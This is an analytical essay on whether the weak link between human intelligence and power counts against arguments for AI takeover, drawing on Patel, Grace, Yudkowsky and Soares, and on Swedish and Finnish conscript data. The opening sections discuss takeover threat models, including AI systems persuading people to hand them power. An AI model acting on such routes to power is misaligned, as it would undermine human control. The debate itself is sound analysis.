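# Why the most intelligent people do not rule, and whether the narrow range of human intelligence explains it

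## The argument and its terms

Writers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often start from humans' power over other animals. Humans keep lions in zoos, though lions are stronger and faster, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. These writers argue that a machine far more intelligent than any human could come to control humans in the same way. Critics reply that the most intelligent people do not rule other people. The best mathematicians of a generation, for example, seldom hold political office. Defenders of the warning usually answer that people differ too little in intelligence for their case to show what a much larger difference would do. Whether that answer works depends on what "intelligence" and "power" mean, and on which of two different claims the defender is making.

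### The observation

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes, "The physicists are not running the world." He guesses, without offering figures, that extreme power might correlate less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height.

Patel accepts that AI systems could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. But he thinks people confuse an AI that seeks power with one that is superb at science and technology. AI companies currently make their systems smarter by training them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks getting better at those tasks is not strongly connected with getting power. He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world. One reader of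 the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a machine need not specialise as people do. With the right training data, the reader wrote, an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and thousands of copies could work together.

Almost four years earlier, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts had made the same observation with more evidence in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. One gap concerns the step from intelligence to control. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives seem to be smarter than the public on average, but only slightly. Mensa, the society for people with high test scores,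 "isn't a major force in the world". Many people who become famous through cognitive skill do so by displaying it, as novelists and comedians do, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become very rich or famous. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, Grace would expect using it for decisions to be at least as rewarding as displaying it, though she allows that the pattern may only reflect which fields have winner-takes-all markets. She also points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them.

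Grace grants that intelligence helps a person gain power when all else is equal. So do money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty, and an AI system may start with few of these. The argument for AI takeover assumes that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs an advantage in everything else, and she knows of no reason to believe that. She distinguishes two claims. The first is that whoever has more control now will have a still larger share later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent now will have a larger share later, even if a rival starts with more control. The takeover argument depends on the second claim if a new AI system starts with no property or rights. Grace describes a world in which that claim is false. Many AI systems pursue their aims there, but they cannot vote, hold property or collect wages, and people treat them with suspicion. Even in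 that world, she sees a constant risk that persuasive systems will talk people into handing them power. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

Patel and Grace use the same observation for different purposes. Patel doubts that the ability AI companies are now increasing is the one that wins power, while Grace doubts that any ability, however great, reliably overcomes a bad starting position.

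### What "intelligence" and "power" mean

Tested intelligence is what cognitive tests measure. Psychologists usually report it as IQ, on a scale set so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the mean, which for IQ is between 85 and 115. The IQ of 130 in Grace's earnings figure is two SDs above the mean, a level about one person in 44 reaches. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on the others, and the general factor, or g, is the common component behind those correlations. When Patel calls the reasoning in games such as Go and Diplomacy "g loaded", he means it draws heavily on this component.

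AI researchers tend to use "intelligence" in a broader sense, to mean the ability to achieve goals. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, collected 71 definitions of intelligence, 18 of them from AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, went through the list in his 2008 post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One of the 18, by Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide this ability into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is acting to reach the outcome one wants. On this account, the chess program Stockfish does the work of intelligence within chess, and the stock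 market does it for short-term share prices, regardless of how they work internally.

Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they use proxies such as office, income or wealth, which track power only loosely. A well-paid surgeon, for example, commands very few people. Grace calls the concepts of power and control vague, and adds that one party can gain control without another losing any.

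A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction, similarly defines it as a mind "much more intelligent than any human". Grace uses "superhuman" for systems that are only "somewhat more capable than the most capable human", so an argument that works for the larger gap may not work for the smaller one.

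Patel found a problem with the broad sense of intelligence when someone asked him what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definition also makes the claim that intelligence brings power useless for prediction, because we could find out that a machine is intelligent only by watching it win. If intelligence instead means performance on tests, how strongly it is linked to power, if at all, is an empirical question.

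Yudkowsky had offered a partial solution to this circularity in another 2008 post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its success in bringing about what it prefers, divided by the resources it needed. A sitting president achieves a great deal, but does so with an army and a treasury, so the division lowers the score. This works for heirs and incumbents, but less well for Stalin, a shoemaker's son who began with almost nothing. Legg and Hutter's definition handles his case better because it specifies a "wide range" of environments. Ability in their sense concerns how an agent would do across many environments, while a career is a single run through one, with luck affecting the result. Stalin's rise within the Bolshevik party is weak evidence about how he would have done as a chemist or a shipowner. Goal-achieving ability is therefore distinct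 from power. But nobody has tested heads of state in many environments, so people who use the broad sense of intelligence usually infer the ability from the outcome, which makes the reasoning circular again.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute the observation about nerds and politicians. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, another page of their supplement, they reply that by intelligence they mean the property that separates humans from mice, and that the difference between nerds and jocks is irrelevant. They point out that charisma, like engineering skill, comes from processes in the brain. An AI with everything that separates human brains from mouse brains would have an orator's skills as well as a physicist's.

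This clarification is fair, but if intelligence includes charm and cunning, a system's rising scores in mathematics and coding are not enough to show that it is becoming more intelligent in the relevant sense. Patel doubts this inference. An argument for takeover fails if it uses the narrow sense to show that AI is becoming more intelligent and the broad sense to show that intelligence brings power. Critics can make the opposite mistake by citing physicists' lack of political influence, which is evidence about tested intelligence but much weaker evidence about the ability to achieve goals.

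### The narrow-range reply

Grace states the standard reply herself, as an objection she expects to meet. Humans may be so similar in capability that, even if intelligence mattered much more than other traits, nobody could see this by looking at humans. A commenter on *Against Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a related point in statistical language. The commenter thought the post exaggerated how little power has to do with intelligence among people, and added that in any case the human pattern need not hold for an "out-of-distribution" superintelligence, meaning one outside the range of cases that the pattern comes from. Written out in full, the reply has four premises:

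1. Among humans, power follows ability only weakly.
2. Humans differ little in ability compared with the differences between species.
3. Other causes of power, such as birth, allies, ambition and luck, swamp differences as small as those among humans.
4. Those other causes would not swamp a large difference.

Motor racing roughly illustrates the last two premises. If competing engines differ in power by one per cent, drivers, tyres and accidents decide most races, and the results will show almost no advantage for the best engine. Those results would not imply that engines hardly matter, or that a car with five times the power would finish in the middle of the field.

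The first premise is the critics' own observation, which the defender accepts for the sake of argument. The argument depends mostly on the second, which people often assert by drawing a line, as in Yudkowsky's well-known scale on which the village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter post that restates this picture, dismisses as a quibble the complaint that nobody can arrange every creature, person and machine along a single line. It compares the complaint to doubting that machines can be larger than humans because "largeness" is ill-defined. That seems right for the claim that a machine could be *more* intelligent than any person, which needs only an ordering. But the second premise, that the gap between two people is small beside the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, compares the sizes of gaps, which requires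 a scale with units.

The size of the human range, the distance between the least and the most able healthy adults, depends on how it is measured. All human brains are nearly identical in design, and some people have inferred that AI would therefore pass through the whole range in a moment. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects that inference. It agrees that human brains are very similar, but argues that this implies very little about how hard it is to engineer the step from a dull mind to a brilliant one. Two people whose brains are similar in design can still differ greatly in what they can do.

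The usual support for the fourth premise is a comparison with animals. Alexander writes that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions and that it has given them total control, in a contest that lions cannot even comprehend. He also raises an objection: a single human among a pack of lions, with no materials for building anything, "is going to get ripped to shreds". He answers that a superintelligence would be better placed than that human because it would have all of human civilisation and technology to manipulate. This may be true, but it makes the fourth premise conditional, because a large difference in ability then wins only if the abler party also has resources and time to use them.

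### Two versions of the reply

People use these premises to support two conclusions, often without marking the change from one to the other.

According to the explanatory version, the ablest people do not rule because the range of human intelligence is narrow. This version depends on all four premises. It also implies that the ablest would rule in a society nobody has seen, one where people differed far more in ability but everything else was the same.

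According to the evidential version, we can infer little about what would happen with a superintelligence from the weak link between intelligence and power among people, because no human has ever exceeded other humans in intelligence by as much as a superintelligence would. This version assumes only that the gap would lie well outside the range anyone has observed, so it does not require an explanation of why the most intelligent people do not rule.

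The evidential version can hold where the explanatory version fails, because it requires less. Suppose that people differ enormously in ability, and that courts, elections and jealous rivals prevent the ablest from turning their ability into power. The explanatory version is then false, because the range is not narrow. But those courts, elections and rivals have only ever constrained human beings, so their success leaves open whether they could contain a mind as far above the ablest citizen as that citizen is above a child. Anyone who accepts the explanatory version must also accept the evidential one, because if small gaps in ability explain why intelligence and power are only weakly linked, that weak link is a poor guide to the effect of large gaps.

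The evidential version is easier to defend but achieves less, because it removes an objection to AI takeover without adding anything in favour of it. The fourth premise therefore still needs other support, which in practice comes from the comparison between species. The evidential version also limits what the defender can infer from human history. Alexander cites Hitler, who used oratory to take over a continent, and Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design to an internet forum, as lower bounds on what a superintelligence could do. These cases show that such outcomes are possible for a mind with ordinary resources, but not that greater ability makes them likely. Showing that would require inferring a general link between ability and power from the human record, which the defender has just said is uninformative about that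 link.

The argument that human evidence cannot tell us about systems beyond the human range is strong for a system vastly more capable than any human. It is weaker for the case Grace discusses, a system only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. That system lies just outside the human range, so what happens to the most capable people is a reasonable first guide to what would happen to it.

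### Grace's rejoinder and the rival explanations

Grace answers the reply by denying the second premise, that humans are nearly identical in performance. She thinks the distance between mediocre and top human performance is often large relative to the space below mediocre. Her example is chess, where players have Elo ratings. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. She puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, which implies an expected score of 100,000 to one. Relying on guesses from a question-and-answer site, she puts the difference between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800 points. If her amateur stands at the bottom of the human range, that range covers between 42 and 83 per cent of the distance from random play to the best human play. She adds that chess programs reached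 amateur level in the 1950s, roughly when research began, and world-champion level only in 1997, so they took some four decades to cross the human range.

That evidence comes from one game, and her lower figure is a set of guesses, the highest of which is seven times the lowest. Chess ratings also reflect years of practice, so the 2,000 points may measure training as much as ability. The claim needs testing on other tasks and with other measures. If people differ widely in the abilities that matter for power, the explanatory version of the reply is false. Grace's observation would then be more troubling for anyone who expects intelligence to prevail, because large advantages in ability would already be failing to bring people power. The evidential version would still hold, but only for systems well beyond the human range.

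If the narrow range does not explain the modest position of the ablest people, something else must. There are three main candidates, which could all be true together. The first, levelling, is that coalitions, law, custom and markets limit what an individual can gain from superior ability. This fits Patel's remark that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. The second is that power depends on particular abilities and drives, such as persuasiveness and the desire to rule, which intelligence tests measure poorly or not at all. The third is that intelligence increases the power of groups more than that of their individual members. Patel suggests this when he contrasts the strong link between a nation's average IQ and its fortunes with the modest link between a person's IQ and income.

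## How far power follows tested intelligence among people

The first premise of the narrow-range reply is that power follows ability only weakly among humans. Patel and Grace support this mostly with examples and rough estimates, but Sweden has records that allow a proper test. For decades the Swedish army tested almost every young man at about 18, before he had a career. The state also registers what people earn, what work they do and who stands for election. Researchers have linked these records, so they can look up how mayors and chief executives scored as teenagers.

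The army's written cognitive test covered problem solving, induction, and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical comprehension. The army reported results on a nine-point scale with a nominal mean of 5 and an SD of 2, so one point is half an SD, or 7.5 IQ points. The middle 20 per cent of men got a 5. The next 17, 12 and 7 per cent got a 6, 7 and 8, and the top 4 per cent got a 9, with the percentages below 5 mirroring those above. Conscripts had a reason to try hard, because better results led to better postings. But the scores cover only men and don't separate those within the top 4 per cent, so a bright engineer and the best mathematician of his generation would both get a 9.

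### Politicians, executives and professionals

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to lists of everyone who ran for municipal or national office. They also compared the politicians with chief executives and with professions that attract able people. The table gives each group's averages for 2011, with the cognitive scores also converted to IQ. For the leadership score, army psychologists interviewed only the men who had scored at least 5 on the cognitive test, and rated their maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability.

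| Group | People in group | Cognitive score | Rough IQ | Leadership score | Earnings (thousand kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 8,870 | 5.9 | 107 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 247 | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 320 | 6.4 | 111 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 6,825 | 5.8 | 106 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6,885 | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
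| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 1,470 | 6.7 | 113 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 5,308 | 6.8 | 114 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic political scientists | 306 | 6.8 | 114 | 5.8 | 513 |
| Academic economists | 248 | 7.0 | 115 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 29,514 | 7.4 | 118 | 6.5 | 640 |

The group sizes in the second column include women and others without army scores, so the averages are based on fewer people. The scores still fit the pattern Patel and Grace describe, in which people in professions that select by examination score higher than those who run towns, parliament and companies. Doctors score highest, a full point above members of parliament. Academic economists outscore every group of politicians and executives but earn less than most of them.

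The politicians are still well above average. When Dal Bó and colleagues pooled six elections between 1991 and 2010, counting politicians once for each election they won, mayors scored 0.68 SD above the male population and members of parliament 0.84 SD. If scores follow the normal curve, the average member of parliament outscored about 80 per cent of Swedish men. Grace's statement that representatives are only slightly smarter than the public understates the gap in Sweden. Average scores also rise with rank, from 5.6 among candidates who failed to win a council seat to 6.0 among councillors, 6.4 among mayors and 6.7 among members of parliament.

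Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that ability rises steadily with political power, but Swedish members of parliament score slightly higher than mayors, who may hold more power. By the researchers' own account, municipalities spend about a quarter of national income and employ a fifth of the workforce, and Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

Economic theory had led the researchers to expect less able politicians than they found, because able people earn more outside politics and so give up more by entering it. Sweden seems to avoid this problem partly because full-time posts pay well and partly because many people want to serve. Parties also favor able candidates. On a typical party list, the candidate in first place has a higher cognitive score than the candidates in every lower place. Able Swedes who rise in politics do so largely because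 colleagues notice their ability and promote them, rather than because they outwit rivals.

The best evidence for business comes from *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), which matched the army's records to nearly all the men running Swedish companies. Its sample has 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some time between 2004 and 2010. Heads of firms with total assets under 100 million kronor (about $13 million) averaged 6.02 on the intelligence test, against 5.15 for the male population. The average rises to 6.60 and 6.84 in the next two size groups, and to 7.16 for the 148 men who ran firms with more than 10 billion kronor in assets. Those 148 men averaged about one SD above the male population, higher than the lawyers in the same data, level with the engineers and below the doctors.

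Patel's guess that extreme power might correlate less with abstract reasoning than with height fails among Swedish executives. The heads of the largest firms were 4.4 centimetres taller than the average man, which is about two thirds of an SD. The median executive in this group was taller than 74 per cent of men, but outscored 83 per cent on the cognitive test and 92 per cent on the psychologists' interview rating, which Adams and colleagues call noncognitive ability. Patel could still be right about presidents, because running a large company is not extreme power of the kind a head of state has.

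Men who ran a company that an older relative had built scored 5.73 on average, and founders who ran their own family firms scored 5.77, compared with 6.29 for executives of companies no family controlled. Part of the gap reflects the smaller size of family firms, but a difference of roughly a quarter of an SD remains among firms of equal size. The heirs' lower scores are unsurprising, because nobody picked them from a wide field. But the founders won their positions themselves, and they scored only about a third of an SD above the average man.

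### What an average of +0.85 SD implies

Executives with 250 or more employees score 6.7 on average, which is 0.85 SD above the nominal mean. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make the same conversion in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, as part of an argument about which jobs reward intelligence. The average describes people who already hold these posts, so this seemingly small advantage doesn't show how much a high score improves someone's chance of getting one. Finding that requires a different calculation.

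Suppose the executives' scores follow a normal curve with the same spread as the population's but a mean 0.85 SD higher. A person's chance of being an executive is then proportional to the height of the executives' curve at that person's score, divided by the height of the population's curve at the same score. For a person z SDs above the population mean, this ratio is e^(0.85z − 0.85²/2). Dividing the ratio at z = 2 by the ratio at z = 0 gives e^(0.85 × 2), which is about 5.5. So a man with an IQ of 130 would be about five and a half times as likely as a man with an IQ of 100 to run such a firm, even though the typical head of one has an IQ of only 113.

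Executives' scores cluster more tightly than the population's, so the assumption of equal spread is wrong in detail. But Adams and colleagues give the share of executives at each score, so the estimate can be checked without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. Men who scored 9, who average slightly more than 2 SDs above the mean, were twelve times as likely as men who scored 5 to be executives in the largest firms. The ratio was 5 in the next size down, then 3.5, and only 1.6 in the smallest firms. The twelvefold figure is uncertain because it rests on 25 executives who scored 9 and 11 who scored 5, but the estimate of 5.5 is clearly of the right order of magnitude for big companies.

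The equal-spread model also fails at the bottom of the scale. It predicts that about a dozen of the 148 heads of the largest firms would have scored below 5, but only one did. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits they studied seem "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. There is strong evidence for "not sufficient" too: more than 60,000 Swedish men matched or beat the median head of a large firm on a combined measure of cognitive score, interview rating and height. About 18,000 of them, a third of those whose occupation was known, worked in corporate management, which is more than a hundred for every head of a large firm. This makes it hard to argue that able men simply preferred medicine or research.

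The most intelligent people do not rule partly because posts are scarce and partly because extremely intelligent people are scarce. If the formula is extended to +4 SD, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches, someone at that level would be 30 times as likely as an average person to run a firm with 250 or more employees. But there are so few such people that they would make up only about one in 1,200 of the executives, or roughly one of the 1,470 in the 2011 data. A nine-point score cannot confirm that the formula holds that far out. If it does, the most intelligent people would be nearly absent from these jobs in a country where intelligence greatly improved the chances of getting one. Their absence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is useless for gaining power.

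The Swedish figures support only a narrower form of the first premise. A man's score is of very little use for predicting whether he will hold a powerful post, because almost nobody holds one. But within the range the test can measure, a higher score still raises his chances several times over.

### Income

Researchers can study far more people by looking at income than by looking at who holds office, but two groups of them disagree about the highest earners. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the army test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. They expected ability to matter less among the successful, because theories of social stratification hold that success at that level depends mainly on family background and on early success leading to more success. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about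 €60,000 a year average ability stopped rising and stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

They found a similar but weaker plateau for occupational prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to cognitive ability. Scores can still differ widely between these occupations, as they do between doctors and members of parliament in the table above, but the more prestigious occupations are not the ones with the higher scores. One of the researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and the social environment a person is born into probably play a major role among top earners.

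The economist Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated this analysis for Finland, which also conscripted and tested its men. His military data cover 476,000 men, and he averaged their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Up to the top tenth of earners, his curve looks almost the same as the Swedish one. Average ability is flat across the lower-earning 40 per cent of men and then climbs. Within the top tenth, the Finnish curve gets steeper, whereas the Swedish one levels off. Finnish men in the top 1 per cent of earners averaged the 80th percentile of cognitive scores, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Of those top earners, 29 per cent had the highest possible score on the nine-point scale.

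Terviö marked the paper as a first draft and "very preliminary", and he could not explain why the two countries differ. He weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible, which favours finding a link, but the army's own nine-point score produced the same shape. Statistics Finland had replaced each wage in the top 1 per cent with the median of that group, which should flatten the top of the curve rather than steepen it. The plateau may well be real in Sweden, but one country on each side is too little evidence to treat it as a general fact about rich people.

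Occupation might account for some of it. In the data of Adams and colleagues, Swedish engineers averaged a cognitive score of 7.11 and earned 572,000 kronor a year, while finance professionals averaged 6.32 and earned 1,071,000. Heads of the smallest companies averaged 6.02 and earned 752,000. Moving up the income scale in that range partly means moving from professions that admit people by examination to ones that do not. Average ability could then stop rising with income even if a higher score raised pay within every occupation. But Finland also has engineers and bankers, so this would not by itself explain the difference between the countries.

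The plateau concerns how able people are at each level of income. For the argument about intelligence and power, it is more useful to know how income changes as ability rises. Terviö found that earnings rise with cognitive score across the whole range, in an almost straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile and slightly faster above that. Scores still overlap a great deal between earnings levels. A man who outscored three quarters of the men at the 10th percentile of earnings would score slightly above the median among men at the 80th.

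Adams and colleagues tested whether intelligence becomes a handicap beyond some point, as they suggest it might for chief executives in particular. They estimated a separate effect on executives' pay for each score and divided the top band into four groups, each of about 1 per cent of the population. Pay kept rising with ability in a nearly straight line. Because the analysis covers only the pay of men who had already become executives, it cannot rule out that colleagues find a brilliant leader hard to follow or refuse to promote one. But it is evidence against the idea that companies value their cleverest leaders less.

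Among Swedish men, a cognitive score one standard deviation higher went with about 10 per cent more income, after allowing for height, noncognitive ability and membership of the elite occupations. That understates the benefit, because a high score also helps people enter those occupations. But the income gap at the top is far too large for ability to explain. Heads of the largest firms earned about 12 times as much as ordinary men, and allowing for cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height reduced this only to 9.7 times. The median man in this group was in the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability but the top 0.1 per cent for income.

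The link is weaker still among the executives. The three traits explain about 5 per cent of the variation in firm size and 7 per cent of the variation in pay, beyond what calendar year and year of enlistment explain. The researchers report about 7 and 9 per cent for the traits, but those figures include the two year variables, which alone explain more than 2 per cent in each case.

### What these measures miss

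Office and pay are both incomplete measures of power. Counting only office-holders leaves out the party organiser who draws up the candidate list and the official who drafts the budget. Pay understates the power of a Swedish mayor, who earns nearly the same as a Swedish doctor but heads one of the largest employers in town. Pay also leaves out ownership, so a man who inherits a controlling stake in a company and draws a modest salary looks powerless in wage data. Good data on wealth might show a weaker link with ability than wages do, since people can inherit a fortune more easily than a salary.

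Holding a post is also different from getting one's way in it. Adams and colleagues followed almost 1,700 executives who had run at least two firms, to see which habits they carried from one to the next. Executives differed in how much they borrowed, invested and bought other companies, but their scores accounted for at most 3 per cent of the variation in any of these policies. The abler executives took on somewhat more debt and made slightly more acquisitions. Their firms' operating returns were, if anything, a little lower, perhaps because struggling companies seek out better managers.

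Sweden also gives able people an unusually good chance of winning office. It has been a stable democracy for a century, education is free, and campaigns for local office cost candidates almost nothing. We cannot infer from these data how Stalin's associates would have scored. In a country where office passes through families or armed factions, the link between intelligence and power could be much weaker, or could depend on abilities that a written test does not measure.

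None of these correlations shows by itself that intelligence causes success. An army test at 18 cannot reflect the effects of a later career. Family background is a more serious rival explanation, which comparisons between siblings can partly test. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the gap in scores between elected politicians and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. When Adams and colleagues compared brothers and held education constant, one SD of cognitive ability went with about 7 per cent more income. The household they grew up in therefore accounts for only a minor part of the politicians' advantage, although siblings can also differ in health, friends and ambition.

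Other traits are harder to separate from intelligence. In any given year about 1.1 per cent of the men Adams and colleagues studied were chief executives, and each SD of cognitive ability raised a man's chance by 0.55 percentage points. Once the researchers allowed for noncognitive ability and height, the figure fell to 0.31. Men who score well on the written test also tend to impress in the interview, so the 0.55 figure includes some of the effect of temperament. But the psychologists saw each conscript's cognitive result before they interviewed him, and some of them probably rated a clever young man as mature and energetic partly because they knew he was clever. Adjusting for their rating would then also remove some of the effect of intelligence.

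## What a weak correlation within a narrow range can show

The strength of a correlation depends on how strongly a cause affects the outcome and on how much that cause varies among the people studied. A weak correlation between intelligence and power could therefore mean either that intelligence brings little power or that people differ too little in intelligence for its effect to stand out from other influences. The narrow-range reply relies on the second possibility.

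### Range restriction

A correlation weakens when one variable varies little in the sample, an effect statisticians call range restriction. In *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, the physicist Small (2017) illustrates it with age and athletic performance. Someone who studied only college students would find almost no correlation between age and running speed, because the students are all about the same age and other differences determine who is faster. Toddlers and people in their eighties still run more slowly than healthy twenty-year-olds.

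Basketball is another example. Height helps a player catch rebounds, the balls that bounce back after missed shots. Nylon Calculus' *More on the NBA Draft and why the tallest men can’t dribble* (2017) points out that height has a smaller visible effect among players who are all at least 6 feet 10 inches tall than in a sample that includes shorter ones. That does not mean a man of 5 feet 6 inches could take the place of the taller players.

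During the Second World War the American air force measured the effect directly. It combined several aptitude tests into a nine-point score for would-be pilots and rejected the low scorers, so it could not see how they would have done in training. In 1943 it recruited 1,311 men without regard to their test results. DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, records that examining boards accepted any volunteer aged 18 to 27 who passed the physical examination and had no criminal record, whatever his score on the qualifying test. The psychologists already had formulas for estimating how rejected men would have performed, but they wanted to check the assumptions behind them and thought real results would convince laymen better than calculations. They kept the scores off the men's service records so that the training schools could not see them.

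Only about a fifth of the men completed the training. Across the whole group, the pilot score correlated 0.64 with success. The Army Air Forces later calculated the correlation for only the men who would have met the entry standards in force at the end of the war, about 13 per cent of the group, and it was 0.18. For one test of coordination, the correlation fell from 0.40 to slightly below zero. The qualified group was small, so its exact figures are unreliable, but a psychologist who had seen only those men would have thought the tests nearly worthless.

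Decades ago, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people it has already let in, as *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts. The Swedish data on executives could be misread in the same way. Test scores, interview ratings and height explained little of the variation in firm size among men who had already become chief executives, but that is a poor guide to how much the three traits had helped them get the job.

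The narrow-range reply extends this reasoning to the whole human species. Healthy adults, like Small's college students, would be a sample from a small part of a much wider range. The air force could test its suspicion by admitting men it would normally have rejected. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment here, because the only minds known to lie far outside the human range belong to other animals, which differ from people in many ways besides intelligence.

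### A model of ability and power

Suppose that a person's power is the sum of two parts:

power = b × ability + everything else

Here b is the amount of power that one extra unit of ability adds, and "everything else" covers birth, allies, ambition and luck. Let σ_A be the standard deviation of ability and σ_N the standard deviation of everything else. If the two parts are independent of each other, the correlation between ability and power is

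r = bσ_A / √(b²σ_A² + σ_N²)

The top of the fraction is the spread in power that comes from ability, and the bottom is the total spread in power. If we measure ability in human SDs, σ_A = 1. With b = 1 and σ_N = 3, r is 1/√10, about 0.32, and ability accounts for a tenth of the variance in power. The values of b and σ_N are invented, but a correlation of this size is common in social science.

If people differed half as much in ability, r would fall to 0.16. If they differed three times as much, it would rise to 0.71, and at ten times as much, to 0.96. One unit of ability adds the same amount of power in all four cases. *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012) makes the same point about r², the share of variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for: r² can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending only on how widely the cause varies.

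An exercise in Carnegie Mellon University's *Homework 9* (2021) applies this to the SAT, an American college admissions test, using figures chosen to resemble real results. With those figures, the correlation between scores and first-year grades is about 0.52 among all test takers but only about 0.19 among those who score above 1250. In both groups, students who score 100 points higher have grades that average about a third of a grade point higher.

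The argument about AI concerns a contest between two parties, so it helps to turn the correlation into odds. If one person is 2 SD abler than another, the abler one has an expected lead of 2 units of power. Their other circumstances also differ, and the difference between two independent draws with an SD of 3 has an SD of 3√2, or about 4.24. If everything follows the normal curve, the abler person ends up with more power about 68 per cent of the time. An observer who knew only a few dozen careers could easily miss this advantage.

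A gap of 20 units, with b unchanged, illustrates the narrow-range reply. The abler party's lead is then 4.7 times the SD of the difference in circumstances, and that party comes out ahead more than 99.999 per cent of the time.

### Why the most powerful are rarely the ablest

The same model reproduces the observation that started the dispute. A person with one-in-a-million power is 4.75 SD above the mean in power. Their expected ability is r times that figure, or about +1.5 SD, which is an IQ of 122 to 123. Individuals vary widely around this average. About one in 18 people at that level of power would be below average in ability, and only about one in 3,200 would have one-in-a-million ability.

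By the same calculation, a person of one-in-a-million ability has an expected power of +1.5 SD, roughly the top 7 per cent. Someone with that much power is comfortable and perhaps respected, but does not run a country. In this model, more ability improves a person's chances of gaining power at every level. The ablest people still almost never rule, but a person of one-in-a-million ability is about 1,100 times as likely as someone of average ability to reach one-in-a-million power.

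*Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains the reason with an even simpler case, in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, in equal measure. By the essay's rough count, there are about 500 people at +3 SD in intelligence for every 10 at +4 SD. The 10 will mostly be near average in conscientiousness. About a dozen of the 500 should be at least 2 SD above average in conscientiousness, and they will be richer than a typical member of the 10. The richest person therefore tends to come from the larger group at +3 SD.

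The essay considers another explanation, that too much of a good quality does harm. A very tall player might be clumsy, and a very high IQ might bring its own problems. The essay's author expects such trade-offs to be common but doubts that they explain a pattern that appears almost everywhere. For example, the tallest people are not the heaviest, and the fastest runners are not the best footballers. The arithmetic can produce this pattern without any trade-off.

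Selection on several traits can also hide or reverse a correlation among the people selected. SCORE Network's *Berkson’s Bias* (2026), a statistics teaching module, compares height with a measure of attacking play in basketball. Among all male college players, taller men do modestly better. Among those drafted by professional teams, the link disappears and may even turn negative, because teams take shorter men only if they are exceptionally good in other ways. Scientific American's *What Predicts NBA Success?* reports a similar result for physique and athleticism. Both influenced the order in which teams picked players, but neither predicted which professionals would be productive once researchers had allowed for earlier performance.

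Small argues that successful scientists with poor test scores probably had some other strength that got them admitted, so citing them does not show that the test has no predictive value. Similarly, if power depends on several things, there should be many dull ministers and unworldly geniuses. Pointing to them therefore cannot settle how much intelligence contributes.

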